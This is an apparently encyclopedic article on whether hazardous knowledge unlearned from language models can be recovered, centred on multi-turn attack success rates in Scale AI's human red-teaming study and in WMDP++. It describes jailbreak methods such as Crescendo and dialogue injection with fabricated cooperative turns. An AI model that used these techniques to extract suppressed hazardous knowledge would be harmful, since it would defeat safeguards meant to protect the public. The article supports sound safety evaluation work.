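# Multi-turn attack success rates as a test of whether unlearned hazardous knowledge can still be elicited

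## What unlearning is meant to do and what an attack success rate counts

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, a chosen body of knowledge. The idea grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers asked how a company could comply once a model had learned from the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the aim widened with generative AI, so that developers now hope to unlearn copyrighted characters, whole topics and dangerous science as well as single records. One way to test whether a model has unlearned dangerous science, such as dual-use biology (biology that can be used for both medicine and weapons), is to try to elicit it through questions,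 often over several turns. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions for which the knowledge comes back.

### Why developers want the knowledge gone

Developers usually guard against misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, and a jailbreak (an input written to get around the model's safety training) can elicit it. Developers could instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, but a user with permission to train the model further can put the material back. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, therefore proposed that companies unlearn hazardous knowledge just before deploying a model. A jailbreak might still get such a model to answer a harmful request, but the answer would not contain the hazardous knowledge. Because much of this knowledge also helps defenders, they suggested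 that companies give vetted researchers access to the original model.

The argument holds only if the knowledge is absent from the model. If the knowledge is just hard to reach, unlearning is another barrier like refusal, and a persistent enough questioner may get past both.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that are both called "unlearning". Removal targets the influence of training data on the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), while suppression targets the model's outputs. Nobody can find and delete an individual fact in the parameters, so the closest thing to literal removal is to train a new model from scratch without the offending data. The technical literature often calls this the "gold standard", but it is usually too expensive for large models.

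Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match the result of retraining without the data to be forgotten. Because training involves chance, each procedure yields a distribution of possible models rather than a single one. On their definition, unlearning succeeds when its distribution is within a stated tolerance of the one retraining would produce. Most work on hazardous knowledge does not attempt this. It starts from a topic rather than an exact list of documents, and it has no retrained model to compare with.

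Retraining would not settle the safety question, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without a given document may still produce something like its content from the rest of its training data. The risk of misuse depends on whether anyone can get the knowledge out. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027) states the strictest form of the requirement, which is that no method should be able to recover what a model has truly unlearned.

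The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes a state between suppression and removal, in which unlearning has weakened the knowledge inside the model but not eliminated it, so an attacker may recover part of it. Many developers deliberately settle for less than removal because thorough removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which scales badly and may damage its other abilities. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of the field, describes suppression as the pragmatic alternative.

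### Four ways to unlearn

Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its prediction loss, which is small when the model gives the text high probability. Gradient ascent (GA), the simplest unlearning method, instead raises the loss on the forget set, the text to be unlearned, so that this text becomes improbable. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported that GA made models forget chosen passages with little or no harm to the general performance of larger models. However, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found a failure they named catastrophic collapse. The loss has no upper limit, and GA keeps changing the parameters about as strongly after the model has stopped predicting the text as it did before. The model keeps drifting until it produces gibberish on every subject.

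Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a fix for GA. It adapts methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse answer, which here is the forget text. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to this text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is (2/β) log(1 + r^β), averaged over the forget set, where β is a positive constant. Differentiating it gives the GA update multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This multiplier is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes improbable, which weakens the update. As β approaches 0, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO reduces to GA. Both methods act on the probability of outputs, so Yoon and colleagues class them as output suppression.

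RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it reads. Li and colleagues fix a random direction u and a scale c, then train the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards c·u at one layer. The forget loss is the squared distance from that target. A second loss penalises any change in the activations on harmless text, taken from Wikipedia. On hazardous text, later layers then receive large activations that carry no usable meaning, so they cannot build an answer. When Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of RMU models, they recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. But RMU changes the weights of just three layers, and they concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

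Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model towards a specific target distribution. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) take a text on the hazardous subject and compute the probability the original model assigns to it after each of two introductions, one attributing it to an expert and the other to a novice. The target distribution is proportional to P(text) × [P(text | novice) / P(text | expert)]^η, where η sets the strength of the erasure. Training towards it shifts probability from words an expert would choose to words a novice would choose. A further loss trains the model to keep its old behaviour on unrelated text. Gandikota and colleagues also want the unlearned model to write naturally about the erased subject. They tested this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, by having a second language model rate how surprising the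 output was. The original model scored 6.0, the ELM version 10.9 and the RMU version 24.8, with lower scores meaning more fluent text.

### The WMDP questions

Most experiments on these methods use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues published together with RMU. (The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, an announcement of an earlier version, gives 4,157 questions and calls the unlearning method CUT.) Specialists wrote the questions, starting from accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses scores on the biology and cybersecurity parts to judge a new unlearning method.

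Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge, so WMDP asks about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous information. Its score is therefore only a proxy for danger. Li and colleagues immediately excluded any question that domain experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped check the set against United States export controls.

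Li and colleagues filtered 122 sensitive questions out of the biology part and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after RMU. This is some evidence that scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of more sensitive material, though it comes from one model and one unlearning method.

Each question has four options, labelled A to D. In the standard procedure, the tester takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. A model with no knowledge of the subject will average 25 per cent by chance, so successful unlearning should bring the score down to about that level, not to zero. A score far below 25 per cent would be suspicious, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer must still contain it in some form.

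The methods can look very good by this measure. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on Li and colleagues' biology test from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. On the same biology test, Gandikota and colleagues measured 64.4 per cent for the original Zephyr-7B and 29.7 for the ELM version.

The same unlearning method can give different results, however. Gandikota and colleagues' RMU version of Llama-3-8B, another small open model, still scored 49.4 per cent on the biology questions, while Diamant and colleagues' version scored 25.0 per cent. Both versions' MMLU scores fell to about 40 per cent, from 60 or a little more. An attack success rate therefore describes a particular unlearned model with particular training settings, and may not hold for RMU in general.

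### What counts as a success

If an attack tries N questions and obtains an answer graded as a success on S of them, within the time or number of turns the tester allows, its attack success rate (ASR) is S/N. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a success.

Jailbreak research has used the same fraction for years, but there it measures how often a model produces content that its safety training should have blocked, so the model fails by complying. After unlearning, compliance is weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge remains, because a model may answer at length without having that knowledge.

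Suppose a lighthouse's lamp changed from oil to electricity in 1931. One developer trains a model to refuse all questions about the lighthouse. Another takes the same original model and unlearns the lighthouse's history. Testers ask each model the same ten questions, and both models decline two, answer five fluently but wrongly, and answer three correctly. The jailbreak test of the first model counts all eight answers as successes, an ASR of 80 per cent. The test of the second model should count only the three correct answers, or 30 per cent, because a wrong answer, such as a confident paragraph dating the electric lamp to 1954, shows only that the model can write about lighthouses.

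A tester who borrows a grading procedure from jailbreak research will thus overstate how much knowledge survived. The error will tend to be largest for a method such as ELM, which trains the model to write like a fluent novice, and smaller for one that leaves the model producing gibberish. Grading for correctness has a different problem. It counts the two refusals as failed attacks, yet the model may still contain both answers. A low success rate therefore does not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or only refuses to provide it.

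### Why one direct question is not enough

In ordinary WMDP scoring, the model gets each question once, in a fixed format and with no preceding text. Suppression works best under conditions close to these. GA and NPO lower the probability of specific passages, and RMU's training shifts activations on a specific set of documents. These losses don't guarantee the same effect when someone elicits the same fact in a different way. Yoon and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, note that paraphrasing a question, translating it or mixing it with other material often brings "forgotten" content back. Diamant and colleagues conclude that a method can therefore pass a benchmark by merely lowering the probability of direct answers, while the knowledge stays in the model.

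A conversation gives a tester more ways to elicit an answer than a single question does. A tester who gets the wrong year for the lighthouse can reword the question repeatedly, for example by asking what powered the lamp in 1935. Earlier turns also stay in the model's context, so the tester can first discuss the harbour, the keepers and the arrival of electricity on that coast, until the date follows naturally from what has been said. The tester can also base new questions on the model's replies. If a reply mentions that the last keeper to trim the oil lamp retired early, the tester can ask about that keeper next, which a list of questions fixed in advance could not have included.

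Eliciting unlearned knowledge over several turns does not require an expert attacker. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, observe that chatbot users routinely give feedback, ask for corrections and build up context, whereas most tests of unlearning use isolated question-and-answer pairs. Such tests may overestimate how much a model has forgotten, even when users mean no harm.

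The same freedom makes a success harder to interpret. When the 1931 date appears, it may have come from the model's residual knowledge, from a lucky guess made more likely by the extra turns, or from hints in the context the tester supplied. Experimenters accepted this difficulty because the direct test missed too much. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reported that people talking to an RMU model had recovered dual-use biosecurity knowledge from it.

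## Human red teamers questioning an unlearned model

The multi-turn success rate entered unlearning research through one experiment in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, published on 27 August 2024 by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Most of the study concerns models trained to resist harmful requests. In the smaller unlearning experiment, the team unlearned hazardous biology from a model, then commissioned red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to get the knowledge back by talking to it. Four of the nine researchers, including the lead author Nathaniel Li, had also worked on WMDP and RMU, so the team was testing a method that some of its members had helped create.

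### The unlearned model

The team applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama-3-8B, because they wanted a model that was more capable than Zephyr-7B and matched the other defences in their study. They searched over the number of training batches, the learning rate, the scale c of the random target and the weight α on the loss that protects harmless text. The ranges multiply out to 96 combinations, and the team kept the one with 400 batches, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, c = 50 and α = 5,000.

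The unlearning went well by the usual multiple-choice test. The model's score on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, fell from 70.7 to 28.0 per cent, close to chance, and its cybersecurity score fell from 46.6 to 28.0 per cent. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent, a much smaller drop than in the RMU versions of Llama-3-8B that Gandikota's and Diamant's teams tested. The red teamers' successes therefore can't be blamed on a careless application of RMU or on a model that had visibly failed the standard test.

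### How the red teamers worked

The team sampled 43 WMDP-Bio questions and removed the answer options to make them free-response. This makes a lucky guess much less likely and removes any hints the options gave. However, the 28.0 per cent score on the multiple-choice test cannot serve as a baseline for the new questions, and the team published no score for the original model on them.

The red teamers used a black-box chat interface like those of commercial chatbots. They could hold conversations of any length and switch between three temperatures (settings for how random the model's replies are). They could not see the model's weights, activations or output probabilities, edit its earlier replies, or write the opening words of its next one. Many developers give paying API customers more access than this.

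According to *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, nearly all the red teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, but only a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. The group's membership changed during the study, and its members varied in skill. One who worked on the RMU model mentioned being only a few weeks into the job.

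Because the red teamers lacked biological training, they found it hard to succeed within the 30 minutes allowed in the rest of the study, so the researchers removed the limit. Each person could work for as long as they liked on any questions that nobody else had taken, and the experiment ended after a total of 240 hours of work. Successful submissions took 20.5 minutes on average, which is within the original limit, but this average excludes time spent on failed attempts.

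The team graded every submission by hand as a success or a failure. The automatic grader they used elsewhere classifies replies as harmful or harmless, and they considered it unfit for assessing technical biology. The result therefore depends on how reliably the human graders recognised correct answers.

Letting the red teamers choose their own questions probably did not inflate the success rate, because the denominator was all 43 questions. The team did not report whether anyone attempted every question. If any went untouched, they counted as failures, and more work could only have raised the total. Because the red teamers could spend their hours where they were making progress, the rate describes how much of the set this group extracted with a shared budget, not the chance of success on a typical question after a fixed amount of effort.

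### Twice the success of six automated attacks combined

For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks on the same model and questions. Two were white-box attacks, which use the model's gradients to search for effective text. The other four were black-box attacks, including some in which a second language model writes the prompts. All six used a single turn. The team also reported the union of the six, in which a question counts as a success if any of the attacks succeeded on it.

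| Attack | Access | Attack success rate | Implied successes out of 43 (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | Black-box | 51.2% | 22 |
| Union of the six automated attacks | Mixed | 25.6% | 11 |
| AutoPrompt | White-box | 11.6% | 5 |
| GPTFuzzer | Black-box | 11.6% | 5 |
| GCG | White-box | 9.3% | 4 |
| AutoDAN | Black-box | 4.7% | 2 |
| PAIR | Black-box | 2.3% | 1 |
| ZeroShot | Black-box | 2.3% | 1 |

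The human red teamers succeeded on twice as many questions as all six automated attacks combined, and on more than four times as many as the best single attack, despite having less access to the model than the white-box attacks had. The team concluded that current automated attacks are not enough to establish that RMU is robust. The results support this, since someone who had run only the best automated attack would have reported a success rate of 11.6 per cent on a model from which people later extracted graded answers to half the questions.

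The union bounds only these six attacks at the settings used, although the team called it an upper bound on automated attacks. The settings were the defaults from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and nobody had tuned them for unlearned biology. The programs' separate results add up to 18 successes on 11 questions, so they often succeeded on different questions, and a seventh method might well have added more. People and programs together succeeded on between 22 and 33 of the 43 questions, depending on how far the humans' 22 overlapped with the programs' 11.

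The sample is small, so each question moves the success rate by 2.3 percentage points. The human red teamers succeeded on 17 more questions than the best single program, which is a large lead even for a sample this size. The programs are much harder to rank against each other, since AutoPrompt and GCG differ by one question.

The team asked readers not to treat the results as "a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks". The human red teamers and the automated attacks had different kinds of access and budget. An automated attack stops after a set number of steps, while the people had limited hours but could send any number of messages. Human red teaming also costs orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result. But the team also noted that a real attacker could spend longer or recruit more people, and would usually want only a few pieces of information.

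### Whether the extra turns made the difference

Of the successful submissions on the biology questions, 85.7 per cent took more than one turn. The main result implies 22 successes, but 19 of 22 would be 86.4 per cent and 18 of 21 is 85.7, so the turn count may have left out one submission. The percentage alone does not show that conversation brought the knowledge back, although *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* states that these successes "required" more than one turn.

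The data show how many turns the red teamers used, not how many they needed. Their conversations had no length limit, so most of them would have used several turns whether or not the extra turns helped. Some may have opened with small talk or asked for a clearer version of an answer they already had. The team had no second group limited to one message per conversation, so it could not measure how much the extra turns helped. That group would have needed comparable red teamers with the same questions, the same hours and no limit on the number of conversations.

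The automated attacks cannot stand in for that group either, because although they were all single-turn, they differed from the human red teamers in almost everything else. A person can work out why an attempt failed, notice that a reply is nearly right, replace a hopeless question with a better one, and use what they learn in later conversations. One red teamer described asking preliminary questions to see how the model reacted before making the real attempt, and knowledge gained that way would help even a single-message attack. The gap between 51.2 and 25.6 per cent therefore combines the effects of human judgement, adaptation, time and multiple turns.

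One red teamer's comments are some weaker evidence that multiple turns helped. Asked about the RMU model's weak points, the red teamer named attacks that build up over several turns, but added that the model was still moderately robust against them. This is an experienced person's impression, and the team did not check it with measurements. Multiple turns were not always necessary, since about one in seven successful attacks took only one.

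For future work, the team suggested restricting human red teamers to one turn or condensing successful conversations into one message. They also cited an experiment by Gibbs and colleagues that converted an existing single-turn attack into a multi-turn one to isolate the effect of using multiple turns. That experiment concerned jailbreaks of models with ordinary safety training, so its result may not apply to unlearning, where getting the model to cooperate is only part of the problem.

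### The other success rates in the same study

The main part of the study used 240 requests from HarmBench and followed a much stricter procedure. A red teamer had 30 minutes to obtain a harmful reply and then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second red teamer started again without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer checked each full success against HarmBench's criteria. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer tried and a second reviewer judged the result. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o classified every conversation the reviewers had approved, and the team discarded those it classed as not harmful. This removed 6 to 12 per cent of the approved successes, depending on the defence (our calculation).

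This procedure gave human success rates of 51.7, 70.4, 75.4 and 87.9 per cent against four defences. The team warned against comparing these with the 51.2 per cent for the unlearned model, because the questions and the evaluation differed. Unlimited time should raise the rate on the biology questions, while the extra reviews and the GPT-4o filter should lower the rates on HarmBench. Success also means compliance on HarmBench but a correct answer on the biology questions. Nobody can correct for all these differences afterwards, so a reader cannot infer from the rates whether unlearning protects a model better or worse than the other defences do.

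Despite the warning, the team made such a comparison themselves. They observed that the rate on the biology questions was lower than every HarmBench rate even though the red teamers had more time, and suggested that attackers may need expertise in the subject to recover highly technical knowledge. The lowest HarmBench rate is half a percentage point higher, a difference of less than one question out of 43. The suggestion may still be right. The red teamers' struggle to succeed within 30 minutes is better evidence for it than the rates are, and a direct test would have trained biologists attack the same model.

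### Trouble with harmless topics

Three people answered the questions about the RMU model in an optional survey after the experiment, and all three found the model difficult. Fictional framing, usually one of the more effective tactics, helped little, while disguised or indirect wording worked better. The model tended to produce gibberish when certain words came up, and one respondent complained that it often refused harmless requests. Another was "generally unable to discuss topics even remotely adjacent to the target harm".

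Three volunteers are a small sample, but their complaint is consistent with how RMU works. Harmless text on a related subject may be similar enough to hazardous text to trigger the same disruption of the model's activations. The small drop in the MMLU score would not show this, because few MMLU questions cover topics close to the unlearned material.

Diamant and colleagues later measured the problem on other RMU models. They used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe biology questions on subjects close to WMDP's. The original Zephyr-7B answered 98 per cent of them correctly and the RMU version 47 per cent, although its MMLU score had barely fallen. Their own RMU version of Llama-3-8B scored 26 per cent, about chance. Other language models, but no biologist, checked the questions. Even so, faulty questions are unlikely to explain so large a fall, because the original models answered nearly all of them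 correctly.

Such damage makes a failed attack harder to interpret. The red teamers had no graded success on 21 of the 43 questions (arithmetic). The model may have lacked those answers, or it may have broken down whenever a conversation came close to them, in which case a better way to avoid the breakdown could still elicit the knowledge. Some successes depended on disguised wording, which suggests that the second explanation is right at least sometimes. But a red teamer who describes a concept to avoid naming it may supply part of the answer, which weakens this evidence.

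A later experiment suggests that RMU's disruption is uneven. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, put the multiple-choice biology questions to the RMU version of Zephyr-7B and examined what it wrote. It produced one of the four letters on only 37 per cent of the questions, and 39 per cent of those answers were right. On the rest, the letter with the highest probability was right 25 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The overall score near 30 per cent therefore included a group of questions on which the model stayed coherent and did clearly better than chance. These questions may be further from the text RMU trained on. If Scale AI's model behaved similarly, red teamers who were free to choose their questions would have tended to find the ones on which it still worked.

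### Replications and reuse

Scale AI released the unlearned model, so other researchers can question it again. Scale AI's *Model Card for Llama3-8B-RMU* gives the base model and training settings, and its *MHJ* (2024), a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains the weights and a dataset of successful jailbreaks. The dataset has 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations across the whole study. The team removed all the model's replies and many of the biosecurity items for safety and export control reasons. Without the replies, other researchers cannot judge for themselves whether the original answers were correct.

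Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human experiment by October 2026, and expense is one likely reason. No later paper clearly uses Scale AI's weights. The closest later studies tested other RMU versions of Llama-3-8B, or versions whose origin is unclear, with multiple-choice questions and recovered almost nothing. Jang and colleagues had a language model reword the WMDP-Bio questions in about ten ways, such as removing technical terms, recasting the question as a conversation and translating it. Their RMU model scored 27.7 per cent on the original wording and between 25.3 and 28.3 per cent on the reworded versions. The RMU model that Diamant and colleagues trained stayed at chance under an automated multi-turn attack, scoring 24.8 per cent.

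These results are in tension with the human success rate of 51.2 per cent but do not contradict it. The models were different, and Diamant's had lost far more general ability than Scale AI's. Nobody in the Jang and Diamant tests adapted the questions to the model's replies. The multiple-choice format may also have made the knowledge harder to recover. Jang's team reworded the question but apparently left the answer options alone, and Diamant's team placed the attack text in front of an unchanged question. In both cases the model probably still had to read the technical vocabulary that triggers RMU's disruption. A person asking free-response questions can avoid that vocabulary.

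Another possible explanation for the human result is that the red teamers' wording gave some answers away, or that the graders were too generous. The removed replies would help show whether this happened in the original 22 successes. Without them, people would need to hold new conversations with the released model and ask the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same questions.

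## Automated multi-turn attacks on unlearned models

Scale AI's team compared its human red teamers only with single-turn automated attacks. According to *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, the team left out Crescendo, an automated attack that works through conversation like the red teamers, because nobody had released code for it. Diamant and colleagues have since run Crescendo and a second automated multi-turn attack as part of WMDP++, a benchmark that tests unlearned models on the WMDP questions both directly and under attack. On the biology questions, the two multi-turn attacks recovered a great deal of knowledge from one unlearned model and almost none from the other nine.

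### An adaptive conversation and a fixed one

Crescendo starts from a question and a target model. In its full form, a second language model acts as the attacker. It opens with a harmless message, then bases each new message on the target's last reply, moving toward the question in small steps. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the target has answered the question. The attack returns the transcript and the judge's verdict.

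Dialogue injection also starts from a question, but a program puts a ready-made dialogue in front of it and submits everything at once. The dialogue includes fabricated replies in which the target appears to have agreed to cooperate, and the attacker hopes the target will continue in the same manner. The target answers only once, and the attack needs no attacker model. The attacker must control the target's side of the conversation history, which Scale AI's red teamers could not do.

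The inventors of both attacks wanted to get past refusals. Making an unlearned model more cooperative does not necessarily make it more accurate.

Diamant and colleagues ran a version of Crescendo that was closer to a fixed dialogue than the full attack is. Each conversation had five turns. The first four came from a bank of messages written for biology or cybersecurity, and the fifth was the WMDP question, word for word, with its four options. The program could swap scripted messages depending on whether the model complied or refused, but at most twice per conversation. Gibberish or false statements from the model would probably rarely have triggered a swap. The model's replies, including any gibberish, stayed in the context.

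For both attacks, the team scored the model as in the ordinary WMDP test, by taking the most probable of the four answer letters after the last turn. This avoids disputes over grading and allows direct comparison with the score before the attack, but it ignores everything the model wrote earlier. If a model explained the relevant biology correctly at the third turn and then chose the wrong letter at the fifth, the attack would count as a failure.

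The team also ran a white-box attack, an enhanced version of GCG. It searches for a passage that makes the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original model, so the tester needs the weights of both. The team dropped a fourth attack, PAIR, because it revealed hints about the answers.

### Results on the biology questions

Diamant and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, each unlearned with five methods. Besides RMU, ELM and NPO, they used SimNPO, which drops NPO's comparison with the original model, and OrthoGrad, which removes the part of each unlearning update that would interfere with a small sample of harmless text. The table shows the percentage of biology questions that six of the ten model-method combinations answered correctly.

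| Unlearned model | Original model, asked directly | Unlearned model, asked directly | Dialogue injection | Crescendo | Enhanced GCG (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 65.9 | 26.6 | 45.8 | 54.1 | 49.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 65.9 | 31.7 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 36.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 65.9 | 45.6 | 27.8 | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 69.1 | 33.2 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 69.1 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
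| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 69.1 | 27.4 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 62.5 |

Crescendo doubled the score of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B. It lowered the score in all nine other cases, by up to 12 percentage points.

Conversation seems able to bring back knowledge unlearned with ELM, and other kinds of text had a similar effect. The same model scored 55.8 per cent when the team put ordinary school and college biology questions, with their answers, before the test question. Jang and colleagues raised the score of an ELM version of Zephyr-7B from about 30 per cent to 57.3 per cent by adding unrelated filler text in another language. With the filler in place, classifiers trained on the model's activations could also recover the answers. Crescendo's gradual approach to the question may therefore have helped only by putting suitable text before it.

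Crescendo did not always work against ELM. It lowered the score of the ELM version of Llama-3-8B to chance. On the cybersecurity questions, it raised the score of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B only from 29.3 to 31.1 per cent, while the original model scored 41.8 per cent.

Multi-turn attacks can fail on a model that still has most of the hazardous knowledge, as they did on the OrthoGrad version of Llama-3-8B. Both multi-turn attacks left it at 24.7 per cent, about what a model with no knowledge of the subject would score, but the white-box attack raised it to 62.5 per cent, close to the original model's 69.1. The white-box attack put the same passage in front of every question, so the passage could not have contained all the answers.

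### What a score of 24.7 per cent may mean

Several scores near chance are suspiciously similar. On the cybersecurity questions, the RMU and SimNPO versions of Llama-3-8B both scored exactly 26.57 per cent under both multi-turn attacks, which would be unlikely if they were guessing independently. A simpler explanation is that they chose the same letter for every question, and that letter was correct 26.57 per cent of the time. On the biology questions, 24.67 and 24.74 per cent recur in the same way. This explanation is an inference, because Diamant and colleagues do not report how often each model chose each letter.

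With worked question-and-answer examples in front of the biology questions, the RMU, SimNPO and OrthoGrad versions of Llama-3-8B scored between 24.67 and 24.82 per cent with every set of examples. The original model stayed between 67.6 and 70.9 per cent, so the examples themselves were not confusing. Text in front of the question seems to have made these unlearned models stop responding to the question at all.

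If the multi-turn attacks had the same effect, a chance score after a conversation is very weak evidence about the model's knowledge. A tester could easily check for this by counting how often the model gives each answer letter. A model that gives the same letter for hundreds of questions has broken down under the test procedure, and it would score about 25 per cent whatever knowledge it contained.

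### The Max-JB score

Diamant and colleagues summarise the attacks with Max-JB, the highest accuracy that any single attack achieved on the whole question set. In the table above, it is the largest of the last three figures in each row. Max-JB can differ widely between methods that score similarly under direct questioning. The RMU and SimNPO versions of Llama-3-8B scored 25.0 and 26.1 per cent when asked directly, but their Max-JB scores were 28.1 and 60.1 per cent.

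Max-JB takes the best single attack, whereas the union that Scale AI reported pooled the successes of all the attacks. A union would not work well for multiple-choice questions, because three independent random guesses among four options would include the correct answer 58 per cent of the time. Max-JB largely avoids this inflation.

However, Max-JB mostly measures the white-box attack, which had the highest accuracy in nine of the ten biology combinations. Crescendo did best in the tenth, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B. Max-JB also leaves out the result of asking directly. The SimNPO version of Zephyr-7B scored 45.6 per cent with no attack, but its Max-JB is 41.4 per cent. The maximum should include the direct result, because a worst-case score should never be lower than the score under ordinary questioning.

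A low Max-JB can also result from unlearning that damages a model's wider knowledge. The RMU version of Llama-3-8B had a Max-JB of 28.1, but its score on ordinary high-school and college biology had fallen from 74.7 to 37.9 per cent, and it did no better than chance on the harmless boundary questions. The team describe this model as robustly erased, but it may have resisted the attacks because it could no longer answer biology questions of any kind.

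### Other automated multi-turn evaluations

In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) used Crescendo-style dialogues to test PRISM, their unlearning method, designed to withstand both jailbreaks and further training. They generated the dialogues with the original model and replayed them on each unlearned version. Every model therefore received the same test, but the attack could not adapt to the model being tested.

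A language model judged whether each output was harmful, so the success rate measures compliance more than knowledge. On Llama-2-7B, the dialogues succeeded 24.2 per cent of the time against the original model, 19.6 per cent against the PRISM version and 39.7 per cent against a version unlearned with a method called Task Vector. Task Vector had barely lowered the multiple-choice biology score, from 48.9 to 48.3 per cent, so the model had not gained knowledge and had probably become more willing to answer.

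The lowest rates had a different cause. On Ministral-8B, another small open model, the multi-turn success rate was 17.9 per cent for the original and 3.1 per cent for the NPO version. Yan and colleagues suggest that the NPO version's rate was so low because the model had collapsed and could not produce meaningful output. Its MMLU score had fallen from 64.0 to 23.0 per cent. It scored 24.7 per cent on the multiple-choice biology questions, as did the version unlearned with gradient ascent, which had also collapsed. The same figure recurs in the WMDP++ results, which makes it more likely that some of the models there had collapsed too.

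*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) included multi-turn probes in a test of whether models had forgotten particular people and other named subjects. Each exchange was written into a single prompt, so this was also a fixed dialogue. Across all the indirect probes, information was recovered 63.9 per cent of the time from the original Llama-3.1-8B and 20.2 per cent from the version unlearned with the paper's own method. Multi-turn prompts were among the kinds that still recovered some information. Three of the four rival methods produced models with higher recovery rates than the original, between 70.2 and 74.6 per cent.

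None of these experiments let an attacker respond freely to an unlearned model while also asking free-response questions about hazardous subjects and grading the answers for correctness. Pan and Wang also tested unlearned models in conversation, but they used ordinary interaction without an attacker.

### Why people succeeded where the programs failed

The red teamers obtained graded answers to 51.2 per cent of their questions from one RMU version of Llama-3-8B. In an experiment that differed in nearly every respect, the result for another RMU version under Crescendo was 24.8 per cent.

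| | Scale AI's human test | Automated test by Diamant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 43 free-response | Multiple-choice biology set |
| Attacker | People, with no limit on turns | Five-turn script, at most two substitutions |
| RMU settings | c = 50, α = 5,000, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁴ | c = 30, α = 5, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MMLU before and after | 63.8, then 61.3 | 60.1, then 40.2 |
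| Direct multiple-choice biology score | 28.0 | 25.0 |
| Score under attack | 51.2 | 24.8 |

Diamant and colleagues call their α the intervention strength. If it is the same quantity as Scale AI's α, Scale AI weighted the protection of harmless text a thousand times as heavily, which would help explain why its model lost much less general ability. The two teams may also have started from different models. Scale AI used the chat version of Llama-3-8B, and WMDP++ does not specify whether its experiments did too.

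Severe damage can make a model resistant to attack. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested whether training unlearned models further would bring the knowledge back. On Llama-3.1-8B, three models that unlearning had wrecked stayed wrecked and regained at most 1.2 percentage points. Across four base models, 16 unlearned models regained more than 5 points, and 14 of those had been changed but not wrecked by unlearning. In another case, further training raised a collapsed model's score by partly repairing the model rather than by restoring the targeted knowledge. It is therefore unsurprising that Crescendo failed on a badly damaged RMU model, and its failure does not show that the knowledge was gone.

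General damage to the models cannot explain all the failures of automated attacks, though. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B lost only about one point on MMLU, yet Crescendo lowered its biology score from 31.7 to 26.1 per cent. The RMU models of Jang and colleagues, which rewording barely affected, also kept general abilities close to the originals'.

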